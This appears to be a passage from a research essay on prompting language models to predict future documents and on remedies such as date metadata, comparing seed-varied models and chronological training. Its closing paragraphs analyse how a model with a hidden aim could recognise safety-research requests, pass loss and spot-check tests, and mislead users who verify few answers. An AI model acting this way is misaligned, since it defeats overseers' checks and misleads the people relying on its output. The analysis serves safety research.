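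Nobody varied the surrounding text in the historical case, so we can't tell from it how much that text matters. A direct test would be to give the 2021 prompt to both talkie, the base model trained on text from before 1931, and its modern twin. If talkie's assistant resembled a clerk or a butler while the twin's resembled today's chatbots or fictional robots, the difference would show how much of the character comes from the training text.

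### What the remedies can detect

A user can bring a prompt closer to the training text by asking for work that people might plausibly publish now and adding details that rule out fiction. Developers can also label each training document with its date and source, so that a prompt can specify a future date in a familiar format. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) gives some support for this, although its models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Models trained with date labels dated 100-word passages to within six to eight years on average, while simple baselines were off by 14 to 20 years. Removing every mention of a year made the models only slightly less accurate, so they had learned to date a text from its language.

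Labels may tell a model what the user is asking for, but a label dated 2060 is still new to the model, which may treat it as a mistake. Staying close to present-day text avoids this problem but rules out the documents that would be most valuable. It also doesn't detect a system with another aim, which could recognise an ordinary-looking request for safety research and use the opportunity to pursue that aim.

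**Comparing independently trained models.** As D'Amour and colleagues suggested, models that differ only in their random seed should disagree where the training data leave the response open. To test this, researchers could have every model calculate the probability of the same set of candidate papers and look for large differences. This would work better than comparing the papers the models write, because even one good predictor would write a different paper each time.

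Disagreement among the models is a useful warning, but even ten models that agree provide only weak reassurance. The true rate of divergent models could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate a sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10}\approx0.05$). Few developers could afford ten large training runs. The comparison also couldn't detect a bias shared by all the runs, such as one that led every model to write a present-day paper or gave every model the same hidden aim.

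**Training on the new kind of document.** Once the training data includes many transcripts of real assistants, the loss constrains how a model continues them. Real papers from 2060 aren't available, but developers can train on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. Hubinger and colleagues point out that most of these steps forward in time would be very short, and that skill at predicting the next month may not extend to decades. Researchers could test a longer gap with a model trained on text from before 1931. They could prompt it for papers from the 1960s, then compare its loss on real 1960s papers with its loss on 1920s papers given a 1960s date. This would show whether the model extends trends or only changes the date.

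New training text may also fix only what it directly covers. In the experiment with shifted years, every model learned to state a year at or very near the target, but the year implied by the model's verbs matched the target exactly in only one of eight cases. A developer who checked only the stated year would have missed the mismatch.

A system with another aim would still try to predict the new documents well, so a low loss on them wouldn't reveal that aim. Checking a random sample of outputs against known answers has the same weakness. Hubinger and colleagues note that a deceptive system might recognise the checks, or take the chance that nobody will check a particular answer. If users can verify one answer in 100, a system that misleads them once has a 99% chance of escaping notice.
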